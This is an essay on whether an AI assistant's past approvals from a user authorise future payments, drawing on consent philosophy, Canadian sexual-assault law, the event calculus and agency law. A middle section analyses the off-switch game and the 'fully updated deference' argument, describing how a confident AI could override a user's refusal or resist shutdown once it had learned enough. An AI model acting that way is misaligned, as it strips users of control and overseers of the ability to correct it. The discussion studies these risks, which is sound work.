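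In *R. v. Goldfinch* (2019), a Supreme Court of Canada case, the accused had once lived with the complainant. The trial judge let the jury hear, as context, that they were still "friends with benefits", and the accused described the evening as "typical" or "routine". The jury acquitted him. The Supreme Court upheld an order for a new trial because the evidence about the relationship served only to suggest that the complainant probably consented that night, as she had before. The judgment also recommends telling jurors that only yes means yes, even for an act the complainant has routinely agreed to. *Recommended Jury Instruction in Sex Assault Trials* (2019) reproduces that passage.

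Some reasons for the rule concern the quality of the evidence. In its summary of *R. v. Barton*, another case from 2019, the Supreme Court of Canada calls the two inferences myths "because they are false". In *Goldfinch*, the court says such evidence distorts the search for truth. But the court also relies on complainants' equality, privacy and security, and section 276 requires judges to consider society's interest in encouraging people to report sexual assault. Those reasons would still apply even if past consent had some predictive value.

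The form of the rule also suggests that there are reasons for it beyond the weakness of the evidence. Canadian judges normally exclude defence evidence only if its potential prejudice substantially outweighs its value, so jurors often hear weak evidence and decide how much weight to give it. But section 276 prohibits the twin-myth inferences outright, while allowing sexual history for other purposes under strict conditions. In 1991, the Supreme Court struck down an earlier, broader ban partly because it could exclude evidence that the complainant had a motive to lie.

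Canadian sexual assault law gives another reason. In *R. v. Ewanchuk*, a man made increasingly intimate advances although the complainant said no to each one. The Supreme Court of Canada (1999) held that Canadian law has no defence of implied consent to sexual assault. In *Barton*, according to a summary by the Supreme Court of Canada (2019), the majority held that, for his defence, the accused had to believe that the woman had communicated her agreement, not just that she agreed. A man's certainty from experience that a woman would be willing therefore does not meet this requirement. The Alberta Court of Appeal, in *R v Barton, 2024 ABCA 34*, quotes a related Supreme Court holding that a belief that someone gave broad advance consent to undefined sexual activity is a mistake about the law, so it is no defence.

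The Government of Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026) extended section 276 to evidence that prosecutors want to present and to evidence of sexual inactivity. Prosecutors therefore need a judge's approval before relying on a history of not having sex.

These rules show that a legal system can refuse to infer present consent from past consent for reasons that would still apply with better statistics. They are a poor model for paying invoices, though, because Rosa's bodily security is not at stake and people often agree in advance to a series of payments.

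### When the user says no

An assistant that treats Rosa's approvals as evidence may treat her refusals the same way. Suppose it is 99% sure that a payment would be good for her. It estimates that she refuses 90% of bad payments and, because of her moods, 5% of good ones. When she says no, its confidence that the payment is good falls only to about 85%. If it does whatever it thinks is probably best for her, it will make the payment despite her refusal.

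The evidence reading need not lead there, because a clear "no" is almost conclusive evidence that Rosa is unwilling now. The danger arises when the assistant estimates something further removed from her words, such as her interests or what she would want on reflection, because it can then treat her refusal as a mistake.

This matters for AI designs called assistance games. As *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes them, the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. An instruction to stop is part of that behaviour, so the robot treats it as further evidence of what people prefer.

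*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when such a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person; propose the act and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off. For Rosa's assistant, these options would be paying immediately, asking her and obeying the answer, or dropping the payment.

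Let *U* be the value of the payment to Rosa, which may be negative. Paying immediately has an expected value of E[*U*], and dropping the payment has a value of 0. If Rosa always approves good payments and refuses bad ones, asking has an expected value of E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never lower than either. The advantage of asking over the better alternative is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)}

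The two quantities in the brackets are the expected benefit of the good payments, which the assistant loses if it drops the payment, and the expected harm of the bad ones, which it risks if it pays without asking. If both good and bad payments are possible, Δ is positive, so the assistant prefers to ask. This holds even if it is very confident, as long as Rosa never makes a mistake and asking has no downside.

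Rosa's mistakes change the result. In the table, a good payment is worth 10 to her and a bad one is worth -40. The last column assumes that she is equally likely to give the wrong answer whether the payment is good or bad.

| Chance that the payment is bad | Value of paying immediately | Value of asking if Rosa never errs | Error rate above which paying immediately is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.00 | 9.00 | 31% |
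| 1% | 9.50 | 9.90 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.95 | 9.99 | 0.4% |

As the assistant becomes more confident, it tolerates fewer mistakes from Rosa before it prefers to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general result for a robot whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person lets the act go ahead, π′ is its slope, and *C* is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person responds to how good the act really is. The second is the expected loss if overrides were random. When the robot is certain, the first term disappears, and the robot has reason to defer only to someone who never makes a mistake.

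Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would be of little use. Deference also isn't always desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that when people are imperfectly rational, an agent that acts on their inferred preferences can serve them better than one that obeys them literally.

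But Rosa is an adult, and the money is hers. In the game, she differs from the toddler only in making fewer mistakes. The robot defers because a person's decisions carry useful information, and it has no separate reason to respect her right to decide.

### What happens when the agent has learned enough

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their model is limited because the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision about the off switch. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

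*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, develops this into a broader objection. Suppose an AI is unsure which of three goals is right but believes that people know. If they try to shut it down, it learns that its current guess is probably wrong, and letting them take over may be better than guessing again. But it may do better still by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it has learned all it can, and then pursuing the goal it has inferred. Once it has "fully updated" in this way, it has no further reason to defer, and if it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

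Making the AI's uncertainty permanent does not solve the problem. If the AI believes it can learn nothing more from human behaviour, it will treat a human's attempt to stop it as uninformative too. It will average over the goals it still considers possible and act as though it had one fixed goal.

Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, answered this objection in an exchange with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that an AI that can still learn will act cautiously and ask permission. Continuing to observe is also an action, and unless observing is certain to be harmless, the AI has reason to let people veto it. He also thought the AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out the true goal from the start. If its final estimate of the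 true goal were only slightly wrong, people would probably still do far better with its help than without it.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He expected any learning rule people currently know how to write to end up far from what they value. If someone found a perfect rule, the AI would do what people want but still not let them shut it down. Astral Codex Ten identifies the crux as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

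Yudkowsky's last point matters for consent even if Russell is right about the outcomes. Suppose the assistant has learned Rosa's preferences perfectly and pays only the invoices that are good for her. She may be better off, but she can no longer stop a payment by refusing it. The assistant has taken over a decision that was hers, much as a surgeon would by operating on a competent patient who had refused.

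Other researchers have tried to secure deference without relying on the agent's uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to serve human preferences, and building such an AI is an unsolved problem. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts changes to that goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds separate safety objectives and proves that a small set of them secures deference in a version of the off-switch game where the human and the AI may see different things. Rosa's assistant could follow a simpler rule of the same kind by using her record to predict which invoices she will approve, but treating a refusal as final no matter how confident it was that she would say yes.

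## Approval as a grant that lasts until it is withdrawn

Suppose Rosa told the assistant in March that it may pay any invoice under 400 pounds from a particular supplier. On the grant reading, the assistant may pay one in October because she gave it permission and has not withdrawn it. It needs no new sign that she is still willing. Defenders of this reading have to explain how a few words can change what someone else may do for months, and why Rosa can still undo the change whenever she likes.

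### How a yes changes what someone may do

*Permissive consent* borrows a distinction from the philosopher David Enoch between two ways of giving people reasons. Suppose a woman is walking under an umbrella and her friend tells her that the rain has stopped. She now has a reason to close the umbrella, but only because her friend has drawn her attention to the weather. Enoch calls this triggering a reason. When a colonel orders an attack, the soldiers acquire a duty to attack that they didn't have before, even though nothing has changed except that the colonel has given the order. Enoch calls this robust reason-giving.

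Manson extends the idea to changing reasons in general. To change someone's reasons robustly, a person must intend to change them, intend the other to recognise that intention, and intend the change to depend on this recognition. The person must then act to fulfil those intentions. Almost any act will do if the context is right. In one of Manson's examples, a colonel orders an attack with the agreed sentence "The sun is out in Florida", which describes neither the attack nor the colonel's wishes.

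Rosa's yes resembles an order, except that it removes a duty instead of imposing one. On Manson's account, her yes creates the permission. The assistant has to know what the permission covers and whether Rosa has withdrawn it, but it does not have to keep checking how she feels. If her yes only triggered a reason, like the remark about the rain, it would tell the assistant a fact about Rosa, and the assistant would have to check that the fact was still true before relying on it months later.

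David Owens, whose theory Healey sets out and criticises, reaches a similar result by separating consent from choice. For him, choosing an operation means intending that it take place, while consenting to it means communicating that the surgeon will not wrong you by operating. Owens thinks people have a "permissive interest", an interest in certain acts wronging them unless they declare otherwise, which is separate from their interest in controlling what happens to them. If he is right, Rosa's consent settles whether the payment would wrong her, and evidence about whether she wants it made does not bear on that question.

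Healey doubts that people have such an interest. He imagines a society where everyone thinks it seriously wrong to look at a certain constellation without your consent. If some stargazers secretly look at it anyway, you have no reason to mind. Owens can reply that nobody has a permissive interest in constellations, but Healey objects that we can identify such interests only by looking at where we already think consent matters. Healey thinks the power to consent comes from people's interest in controlling the central parts of their lives and in being able to see that others respect that control. On his view, Rosa's wishes matter more than they do on Owens's, but she still exercises control through what she says and does.

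Healey also points out that consent affects only what one person owes another. If a patient agrees to experimental surgery, the surgeon no longer has a duty to her not to operate, but her consent does not affect other considerations, such as the medical knowledge the operation might produce. Rosa's permission likewise removes the assistant's duty to her not to pay, without giving it a reason to pay. If the supplier announces a 10% discount for bills settled next week, the permission still stands, but paying today would be poor service. On the grant reading, the assistant can therefore act on what it learns about Rosa's wishes, though that information does not cancel her permission.

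### A rule for states that persist

In computer science, *A Logic-based Calculus of Events* (Kowalski and Sergot, 1986) formalizes the idea that a state holds until something ends it. The paper gives logical rules for working out what is true at a given time from a list of events. In its main example, a university hires Mary as a lecturer on 10 May 1970 and promotes her to professor on 1 June 1975, and she leaves on 1 October 1980. A program that follows the rules can derive that she was a professor on 16 February 1978, although no entry mentions that date.

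Kowalski (1992), in *Database Updates in the Event Calculus*, calls the central rule for a simplified version of this system the persistence axiom. In plain notation, it is:

HoldsAt(r, n) if some event e < n starts r, and no event e* with e < e* ≤ n ends r

Here *r* is a state, such as Mary's being a professor, and *n* is a time. Suppose Rosa's log records that she gave the permission on 3 March, and the assistant checks whether it holds on 9 October. The program finds the event that started the permission, looks for a later event that ended it, and returns yes if there is none, however long the gap. In the model of fading evidence, the chance that Rosa was willing fell month by month although nothing had happened.

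The program concludes by default that Rosa has not withdrawn the permission, because it cannot find a withdrawal. Computer scientists call this method negation as failure. If someone later adds a withdrawal dated July, the program drops its earlier conclusion. New information matters only if it shows that something has ended the grant, so Rosa's email asking a rival firm for its prices does not change the answer.

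The method also goes wrong when the record is incomplete. In Kowalski's example, a database records two events: Bob gives a book to John, and later Mary gives the same book to Bob. The program derives that John and Bob both have the book, because nobody recorded how it got from John to Mary. Similarly, if Rosa withdraws her permission and nobody logs it, the assistant's program will still treat the permission as in force.

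Kowalski also points out that when someone deletes the entry "Bob has the book" from an ordinary database, Bob may have given the book away or may never have had it. Rosa's log would have the same ambiguity. If she withdraws her permission in July, the payments between March and July remain permitted. But if a clerk entered the permission under the wrong supplier, the assistant never had permission for any of them. Deleting the entry makes the two cases look the same, so the log should record when a permission began and ended, and record corrections separately.

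Both works allow an extra condition that stops a state from persisting longer than is reasonable for its kind, so a permission could lapse without anyone withdrawing it. The axiom cannot show which states persist. If a programmer applied it to "the tea is hot", the program would conclude that the tea was still hot months after it was poured. The axiom gives the grant reading an exact form, but a separate argument is needed to show that permissions are lasting states.

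### Decisions in the mind can last too

Deciding whether consent is an outward act or a state of mind does not supply that argument. An order lasts and a mood fades, but there are also momentary acts and lasting states of mind, as the table shows.

| | Needed afresh each time the agent acts | Lasts until the person changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent as a state of mind | Feeling willing to let this payment go through | Deciding once to let such payments go through |
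| Consent as an outward act | Clicking "allow once" | Clicking "always allow" |

Manson points out that the silent waiver in Alexander's theory is something a person does, not something that happens to her. If Rosa makes one in March, it is an event with a date, so the persistence axiom can apply to it as it does to a spoken yes.

A decision can even outlast the preferences behind it. Dougherty mentions the philosopher Richard Holton's idea of a resolution, an intention that a person forms with the aim of not reconsidering it even if her preferences change. If Rosa has resolved to stay with the supplier all year, she may come to prefer a cheaper offer without reconsidering her decision. If her resolution counts as consent, an assistant that tracked only her preferences would wrongly conclude that she no longer consents.

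Someone who thinks consent is a state of mind can therefore accept the grant reading, and someone who thinks consent requires communication can still insist that Rosa communicate it again for every invoice. To decide how long consent lasts, we need to know why the power to consent is useful. Healey quotes Raz's view that people cannot create reasons merely by intending to, and that consent creates rights and duties only where there are independent reasons for it to do so. Those reasons may also explain how long a permission lasts and who can end it.

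### Why people can take consent back

In *Fickle consent*, Dougherty takes up a question of this kind, starting with two people who change their minds. Alfred has long wanted an earring and asks Dougherty to pierce his ear. On the morning of the appointment, he worries that he isn't cool enough to wear one and calls it off. Alfred always loses his nerve, and he will later say that the piercing would have been fine. Bethany tells Dougherty that he may cut across her lawn, but takes back the offer because she thinks he stole her garden gnome. He can prove who the real thief is, so he knows that she too will later say he could have gone ahead.

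In each case, Dougherty has received consent before and can confidently predict that he would receive it again, but it would still be wrong to pierce the ear or cross the lawn. By contrast, if Alfred promises to help someone move house, he cannot free himself by saying he takes it back. Dougherty asks why consent is not equally binding.

He rejects two explanations of why people can withdraw consent. The first is that it would be awful for them if the act went ahead against their will. That is true of Alfred having his ear pierced, but Bethany might not even be at home when someone crosses her lawn. The second is that people consent only on condition that they don't change their minds, but Alfred could still withdraw his consent if he had said it was unconditional.

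Respecting people's autonomy means letting them run their own lives, but this doesn't explain why we should follow Alfred's present decision rather than the one he made last week. Both decisions are his, and we do not think people lack autonomy when they carry out an earlier plan or keep a promise. Someone who says that autonomy requires us to follow the present decision is assuming what needs explaining.

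The passage of time does not explain it either. Some philosophers believe that only the present is real and might say that past consent has no force because it no longer exists. But then past promises would have no force.

Another proposal divides a person's life into stages and gives each a separate moral status. On this view, last week's Alfred cannot consent for today's Alfred, just as Alfred cannot consent for Bethany. Dougherty objects that this would make it wrong to give someone a fashionable tattoo that she wants now but will eventually regret, since her later self has not agreed to it. He thinks the tattoo is permissible if she will enjoy it for long enough. The proposal also implies that nobody can make a promise that binds their future self.

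Dougherty concludes that no feature of each individual case explains why people can withdraw consent. He looks instead at which general rule would serve people best, since a good rule can have bad results in a particular case, such as Alfred's. He compares three:

- PRESENT DISSENT: outside binding contracts, we must respect a person's present refusal even if she consented earlier.
- INITIAL CONSENT: a person's earlier consent overrides her present refusal.
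- OVERALL CONSENT: we need a favourable balance of her past and present consents and refusals.

PRESENT DISSENT has two qualifications. The person refusing must be in a suitable state of mind, although philosophers disagree about whether fear or a sudden change of preferences would disqualify her. Other moral considerations can outweigh her refusal. For example, Dougherty may run across Bethany's lawn to escape a violent mob.

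### Flexibility and the risk of error

INITIAL CONSENT would let Alfred commit himself to the earring, and the piercer could set aside the time without worrying that he might back out. PRESENT DISSENT lets people act on what they later learn about the facts and about what they value. The two rules differ less than they seem to, because people can add conditions or promises. Under INITIAL CONSENT, Bethany could make her offer conditional on still wanting it on the day. Under PRESENT DISSENT, Alfred could promise not to withdraw, and to mow his enemy's lawn for a year if he does.

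Dougherty therefore asks what happens when people fail to take such precautions. Under PRESENT DISSENT, someone might lose her nerve on the day of an operation she needs, though he thinks this causes few problems in practice. Under INITIAL CONSENT, a man in love might give his boyfriend permission to enter his home at any time, and be unable to keep him out once they have become enemies. Dougherty finds this more worrying, but he does not treat the comparison as decisive, because he accepts that people might become much more careful if consent were final.

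His other argument concerns mistakes by the person who needs consent. If someone is standing in front of you, you can ask what he wants, and he is the best authority on the answer. Past consent depends on memory, and it may be too late to clear up an ambiguous remark. INITIAL CONSENT would also help people who deliberately ignore a refusal. They would need only one earlier yes to claim in court that they had reasonably taken it to be unconditional.

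The argument about mistakes is weaker for Rosa and her assistant. She is often out when an invoice falls due, but the assistant can look up what she said in March. Dougherty himself says that a written contract leaves little doubt about what the parties agreed to, and a clear log entry leaves similarly little doubt. In the shop, the argument therefore has to depend more on flexibility.

It can probably do so, because the assistant has little to lose if Rosa changes her mind. Dougherty thinks consent should be binding when the other party relies heavily on it and the giver loses little by being held to it, as when a landlord lets a flat to a tenant. Rosa's assistant is spending her money on her behalf, so it has no comparable interest in continuing. The supplier may have one, but that is a reason to enforce whatever Rosa has agreed with the supplier.

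Dougherty acknowledges that his explanation is incomplete. It shows that PRESENT DISSENT is a useful rule, but it needs a broader moral theory to show why useful rules bind people.

### Weighing the whole record

OVERALL CONSENT resembles a system that adds up an entire approval history. Dougherty doubts that there is a well-defined way to do the sum, and says that people could not easily apply one in everyday life or predict how others would apply it. Software makes such a sum easier to apply, because a program with a complete log can calculate any balance its designer chooses. But different formulas give different answers, and it is hard to see why one of them should determine what Rosa has permitted.

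Suppose Rosa approves an invoice every month for eleven months and then refuses the twelfth. If every answer counts equally, the balance is eleven to one in favour of paying. If each answer loses half its weight every month, the eleven approvals add up to 0.9995, just under the refusal's weight of 1. If their weight halves every two months instead, the approvals add up to about 2.4 and outweigh the refusal.

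Rosa would have to know the formula to tell whether saying no would stop the payment. Faster computers would not remove this part of Dougherty's objection. The designer could make every new refusal decisive, but the system would then be following PRESENT DISSENT.

Under OVERALL CONSENT, Rosa's earlier approvals count against her refusal even if everyone knows that she is unwilling. The evidence reading can avoid this problem, because a clear refusal is nearly conclusive evidence that she is unwilling now.

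Both readings are therefore compatible with PRESENT DISSENT, which applies when a person consented in the past and refuses now. In the standard version of Rosa's case, she has said nothing about the twelfth invoice. Dougherty's method could be extended to ask how people should treat silence. If every permission ended unless Rosa renewed it, she could hardly delegate anything, but if every permission lasted until she withdrew it, she would remain exposed to those she had forgotten giving. Dougherty thinks preventing unwanted access matters more to the morality of consent than securing wanted access. That would favour short permissions for acts that could do grave or irreversible harm, and longer ones for small payments that a supplier would refund.

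### Can a permission be irrevocable?

Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, discusses a video that went viral in 2013. A woman named Jessica stands on the edge of a canyon, about to make a hundred-metre jump on a rope. She is terrified and repeatedly tells her boyfriend, Clayton, not to push her. He pushes her anyway and laughs. Jessica later said in an interview that she had told him earlier that day to push her if she could not bring herself to jump, and that she was glad he had done it.

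Jessica had consented earlier because she expected to lose her nerve. Sun nevertheless argues that she revoked her consent on the cliff, and that Clayton wronged her even though she was later glad. Sun compares her to a patient who agrees to surgery on a broken nose but refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon correctly predicts that the patient will love the result and does the cosmetic work anyway, but still wrongs him.

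One argument against irrevocable consent is that nobody can be well enough informed to give it. A woman who knows everything about a dress may be able to agree to wear it tonight, but she is in a worse position to agree to wear it, unaltered, in a year, because her body or taste may have changed. Similarly, Jessica could have watched dozens of videos of canyon jumps without learning how frightened she would be. Sun concludes that such consent is valid until the person revokes it, but that the person cannot make it irrevocable.

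Sun's main argument is that consent protects bodily integrity as well as autonomy, and that people have no authority to deprive their future selves of the means to protect their bodily integrity. Autonomy, as Sun understands it, favours the values a person endorses when calm. Bodily integrity concerns how a person experiences her body at a given moment, including when she is too frightened to think clearly. If consent protected only autonomy, Jessica's calm decision could override her pleas on the cliff.

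Sun supports this with the case of a woman who asks her family to commit her to hospital if she ever becomes suicidal, but begs them not to when the time comes. Sun thinks the family should commit her, but that their guilt is appropriate because they have overridden something important. Their guilt is not strong evidence, since relatives might feel terrible simply because someone they love is in distress.

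Sun recognises a drawback of her view, which is that Jessica cannot authorise someone to help her do what she wants but is too afraid to do alone. Sun replies that people can be glad that someone wronged them, and that Jessica really wanted to jump, not to be pushed.

None of this shows that Rosa must be able to revoke a permission to spend her money. Sun limits the argument to bodies and says that consent concerning property can be irrevocable, as with gifts. But a gift differs from a standing grant. Once Rosa has given someone a chair, it is no longer hers, and no permission remains for her to withdraw. When she lets the assistant pay invoices, the money remains hers until the assistant spends it.

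A lease is a closer comparison, because the landlord still owns the flat while the tenant has permission to use it. Dougherty notes that some leases cannot be cancelled, and that most landlords have to give reasonable notice. He adds that employers may also have to give reasonable notice before ending employees' access to company property. The tenant or employee can rely on a contract or an understanding as well as the owner's consent.

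Healey suggests that whether someone can revoke consent depends on whether she has waived a right or alienated it. She waives it if she releases another person from a duty only for the present. She alienates it if her consent releases him from the duty for some later time, as when she agrees that he can use her car next month. But timing cannot be the whole explanation. If Bethany agreed last week to let someone cross her lawn today, she could still change her mind.

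In another, more helpful example of Healey's, Alison lends Bert a book so that he can finish an essay. Lending a book this way often also gives the borrower a claim to keep it for a while, in which case Alison would wrong Bert by demanding it back early. Healey describes this as something like a hybrid of consent and promise.

Someone who promises not to withdraw an approval may still be able to withdraw it. Suppose Rosa promises the supplier that she will let the assistant pay its bills automatically for a year, then tells the assistant to stop after six months. She has broken her promise, but on Dougherty's view the assistant must still stop. The supplier can complain to Rosa and, if there is a binding contract, may have a legal remedy against her.

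### What counts as withdrawing

If giving consent is an act, withdrawing it is probably an act of the same kind. Manson compares giving consent to calling off an attack, because each removes a duty, and withdrawing consent to issuing a command, because each imposes one. Rosa doesn't need a special form of words to restore the assistant's duty not to pay. She can say "stop paying them" or switch off "always allow".

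Some remarks are less clearly withdrawals. Sun thinks the standard for giving consent that concerns a person's body should be high and the standard for revoking it low. It is seriously wrong to touch someone without consent, but not similarly wrong to refrain from touching someone who has agreed to it. A surgeon should therefore treat a patient's verbal resistance as a withdrawal. The difference is smaller in the shop, where Rosa may lose her supplier if a bill goes unpaid. If she says "I'm not sure about these people any more", the assistant should usually hold the payment and ask what she means.

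A harder case is a change of mind that Rosa has not yet expressed. Suppose she decides on the train home to stop using the supplier and plans to tell the assistant in the morning. The assistant pays one of the supplier's invoices that night. Alexander and colleagues hold that consent can exist without being communicated, so it seems that it can also end that way. On that view, the assistant pays without permission but has a good excuse. Manson says that deciding to give an order is not yet giving one. By the same reasoning, Rosa has decided to withdraw her permission but has not yet done so.

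Manson defends the importance of outward acts with a case about an insincere yes. To please her boss, an employee says the boss may ride her vintage motorcycle, which the employee believes is broken. She would object if she thought it worked. It does work, and the boss takes it for a ride. Manson thinks the boss has not wronged her. A defender of the mental view could reply that the employee did consent, on condition that the motorcycle worked. Manson answers that this would be a strange condition for her to have in mind, particularly if she had disabled the motorcycle herself. If he is right, Rosa could not tell the assistant to carry on and then complain that she had privately withdrawn her permission.

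Outward refusals raise the same issue in reverse. *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* considers a case in which a woman privately wants to have sex with a man but outwardly resists, and he carries on. Alexander and colleagues allow that he acts culpably if he believes there is a significant risk that she is not consenting, and that the law might punish him for attempted assault. But on their view, whether she consented still depends on her own state of mind. For Rosa, this would mean that an order to stop did not by itself end the permission if she was privately content for the payments to continue. That is hard to accept, because she could no longer settle the matter by giving the order.

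An outward act may give or withdraw permission even if the other person never learns of it. In another of Manson's examples, a motorcycle's owner leaves a note permitting a friend to borrow it, but the friend never reads the note. Manson holds that the friend has permission, although she would be blameworthy for taking the motorcycle without knowing this. If withdrawals work the same way, Rosa's permission ends when she emails the assistant, even if the message goes into a spam folder. An assistant that pays the next morning would then lack permission but would not be to blame.

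How useful a standing grant is depends heavily on whether a private change of mind can withdraw it. In the earlier model, Rosa went from willing to unwilling at a rate of 0.04 a month. Suppose she silently withdraws her permission each time she becomes unwilling, but does not silently renew it when she becomes willing again. The chance that the permission still stands after *t* months is then e^(−0.04t). The table compares this with the chance that she is willing, and with a rule that she must tell the assistant to withdraw her permission.

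| Months since the grant | Chance that Rosa is willing | Chance that the permission stands if she can withdraw it privately | Chance that it stands if she must tell the assistant and has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 24 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 1 |

If a person can withdraw an explicit grant without telling the assistant, the grant becomes uncertain even faster than evidence of her willingness, because her willingness can return on its own, while a withdrawn grant has to be given again. The assistant would have to keep asking whether she had changed her mind, so the grant would save her little trouble. If she has to tell the assistant, it can rely on its own record, provided that no message has been lost and the grant has no time limit.

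Dougherty's way of comparing rules therefore supports requiring people to express a withdrawal, at least for routine payments. Rosa loses some flexibility between the train journey and the next morning, but she can avoid this by sending a message from the train. The argument is weaker if withdrawing is difficult. If she could withdraw only by writing to an office that opens on Mondays, holding her to the grant over the weekend would be much less fair.

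The assistant also shouldn't ignore a change of mind it happens to discover. Suppose it sees an unsent draft on Rosa's computer that begins "Please stop paying". On Manson's account, the permission still stands because she has not yet tried to withdraw it. But permission to pay is not a reason to pay that night, and the draft is a good reason to wait until she comes in.

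## Whether repeated single approvals add up to a standing grant

The grant reading is easy to apply if Rosa clicked "always allow" or told the assistant in March to pay such bills. In the original case, though, she approved eleven invoices one at a time and never said "from now on". Her log therefore lacks the entry that the event calculus would require to start a standing permission.

Rosa's approvals do not add up to a standing grant, because each covered a single payment that the assistant has since made. It is also hard to say when a standing grant would have begun. If it began with the fifth approval, the assistant did not need to ask about the sixth invoice, but it did ask, and Rosa answered as if the decision were still hers.

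The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered a much longer series in *Gardner v Hodgson's Kingston Brewery Co* (1903). For well over 40 years, a woman and the previous owners of her property had taken carts and horses through a neighbouring inn's yard, paying the innkeeper 15 shillings a year. She claimed a right of way. The most likely explanation of the payments was "a succession of yearly licences", so decades of permission had not turned into a right. But she was claiming a right that the innkeeper could not take away. A pattern of approvals might more easily establish what the assistant needs, which is only a permission that Rosa can end whenever she likes.

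A defender of the grant reading can reply that Rosa's eleven approvals together amounted to a standing grant, even though no single one did. Another possible reply is that she never made such a grant but lost the right to complain by letting others rely on the pattern. If neither reply works, the record is only evidence of what she wants.

### Permission given by conduct

Under agency law, which governs people who act for others, conduct can give permission. In its terms, the user is the principal, and the agent's power to bind her is actual authority. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of an influential summary of American case law, a principal creates actual authority through a "manifestation" that the agent reasonably understands as her assent to its acting for her.

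Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a chapter of a free law textbook, reproduces section 2.02 of the Restatement, under which this authority covers acts that the principal's manifestations designate or imply, and acts necessary or incidental to her objectives. If the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning counts. Otherwise, the agent must interpret her as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context. Someone hired to drive a package across the country may therefore buy petrol on the principal's behalf, even if she didn't mention it.

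In *Central Surety & Insurance Corporation v. O. & S. Wholesale Company, Inc*, an Arkansas case, Butler (1937) accepts that a principal who acquiesces in a series of acts indicates that the agent may do similar acts in future. The Arkansas Supreme Court had applied the same idea in *Austin Western Road Machinery Company v. Grant County* (1924). A machinery company wrote to a county treasurer in 1912, asking him to send any money he held for its claims against the county, and then let him collect its payments from time to time. When the company later denied that he was its agent, the court held that this course of dealing had given him implied authority.

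A series of single approvals has to be strong enough to support the inference of a standing grant. Drew (1934), in *Brientnall v. Peters*, describes a man who had arranged mortgages for a lender and collected the interest for about twelve years. "In some cases" he had also collected the principal, and she had accepted it. Nobody had shown how many such cases there were or how far apart they were, so the Pennsylvania court refused to infer that he had authority to collect principal.

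The number and similarity of Rosa's approvals would favor a standing grant. But the lender accepted repayments that her agent had already collected, whereas Rosa answered a question before each payment. If her record indicates permission for similar acts, the most similar act is paying an invoice after she has approved it.

*Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises*, a Nebraska case in Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2024), is closer to the shop example. Frank Koricic had signed medical documents for his elderly mother, Manda Baker, for years. He testified that he never signed one without her express permission. When she moved into a nursing home, he signed the admission papers while she was in her room. One of them was an optional agreement to settle disputes by arbitration rather than in court. The trial judge inferred from the earlier signatures that Frank had authority to sign it, but the appeal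 court reversed. It held that he had authority to sign the papers the home required, because he and his mother had agreed beforehand that he would deal with whatever the office needed, but that he had no authority to give up her right to sue. The court did not decide whether the history alone would have covered one more routine hospital form.

### What the pattern is evidence of

A court that infers authority from conduct is finding that the principal actually granted it, not predicting what the principal would say today. *Rausch v. Aronson*, a Minnesota judgment published by Hall Approved, explains that "implied authority" is an inaccurate name because the authority is actual. The principal has expressed it by conduct instead of words, and only the evidence for it is implied.

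Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent* also uses evidence to interpret what someone permitted. As Woodard explains it, evidence counts only if the giver and the recipient must both reasonably accept that it bears on how to interpret the consent. The eleven approvals qualify because Rosa and the assistant both know about them. Her email to the rival firm is little evidence of what she permitted months earlier. If the assistant instead found an old message in which she told it that she likes to see every bill before it goes out, that would count heavily against a standing grant, even if she would happily approve the twelfth invoice.

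On Dougherty's account, Rosa might make a standing grant without meaning to. He holds that nobody can consent by accident, but the scope of someone's consent can differ from what they intended. In Woodard's example, a host tells a friend to bring her dog, thinking it is a golden retriever. The dog is actually a Labrador, and the permission covers it even if the host privately meant to exclude Labradors. Woodard objects that it is unclear why people should control whether they consent but not what they consent to. The objection is more serious for Rosa than for the host, because an unintended standing grant would commit her to an open-ended series of payments.

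Ichikawa identifies another odd consequence of Dougherty's principle. Suppose a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, and the doctor then learns enough about how the patient speaks to be sure what the words meant. Under the principle, the consent now covers the biopsy, although it did not when the patient spoke and the patient has done nothing since. Similarly, Rosa's approval of the first invoice could come to cover the twelfth simply because a pattern built up later.

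A defender of the grant reading can avoid this by treating the eleventh yes as the act that created the standing grant and the first ten as its context. A word often means more between people who share a history. New York's version of the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of American rules for business transactions, gives past dealings a similar role. Section 1-303, as set out in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014), defines a "course of dealing" as conduct in earlier transactions that gives the parties a shared basis for interpreting each other. That conduct can clarify, supplement or qualify their agreement. The section does not say that a course of dealing is an agreement by itself, so there must still be something for it to interpret.

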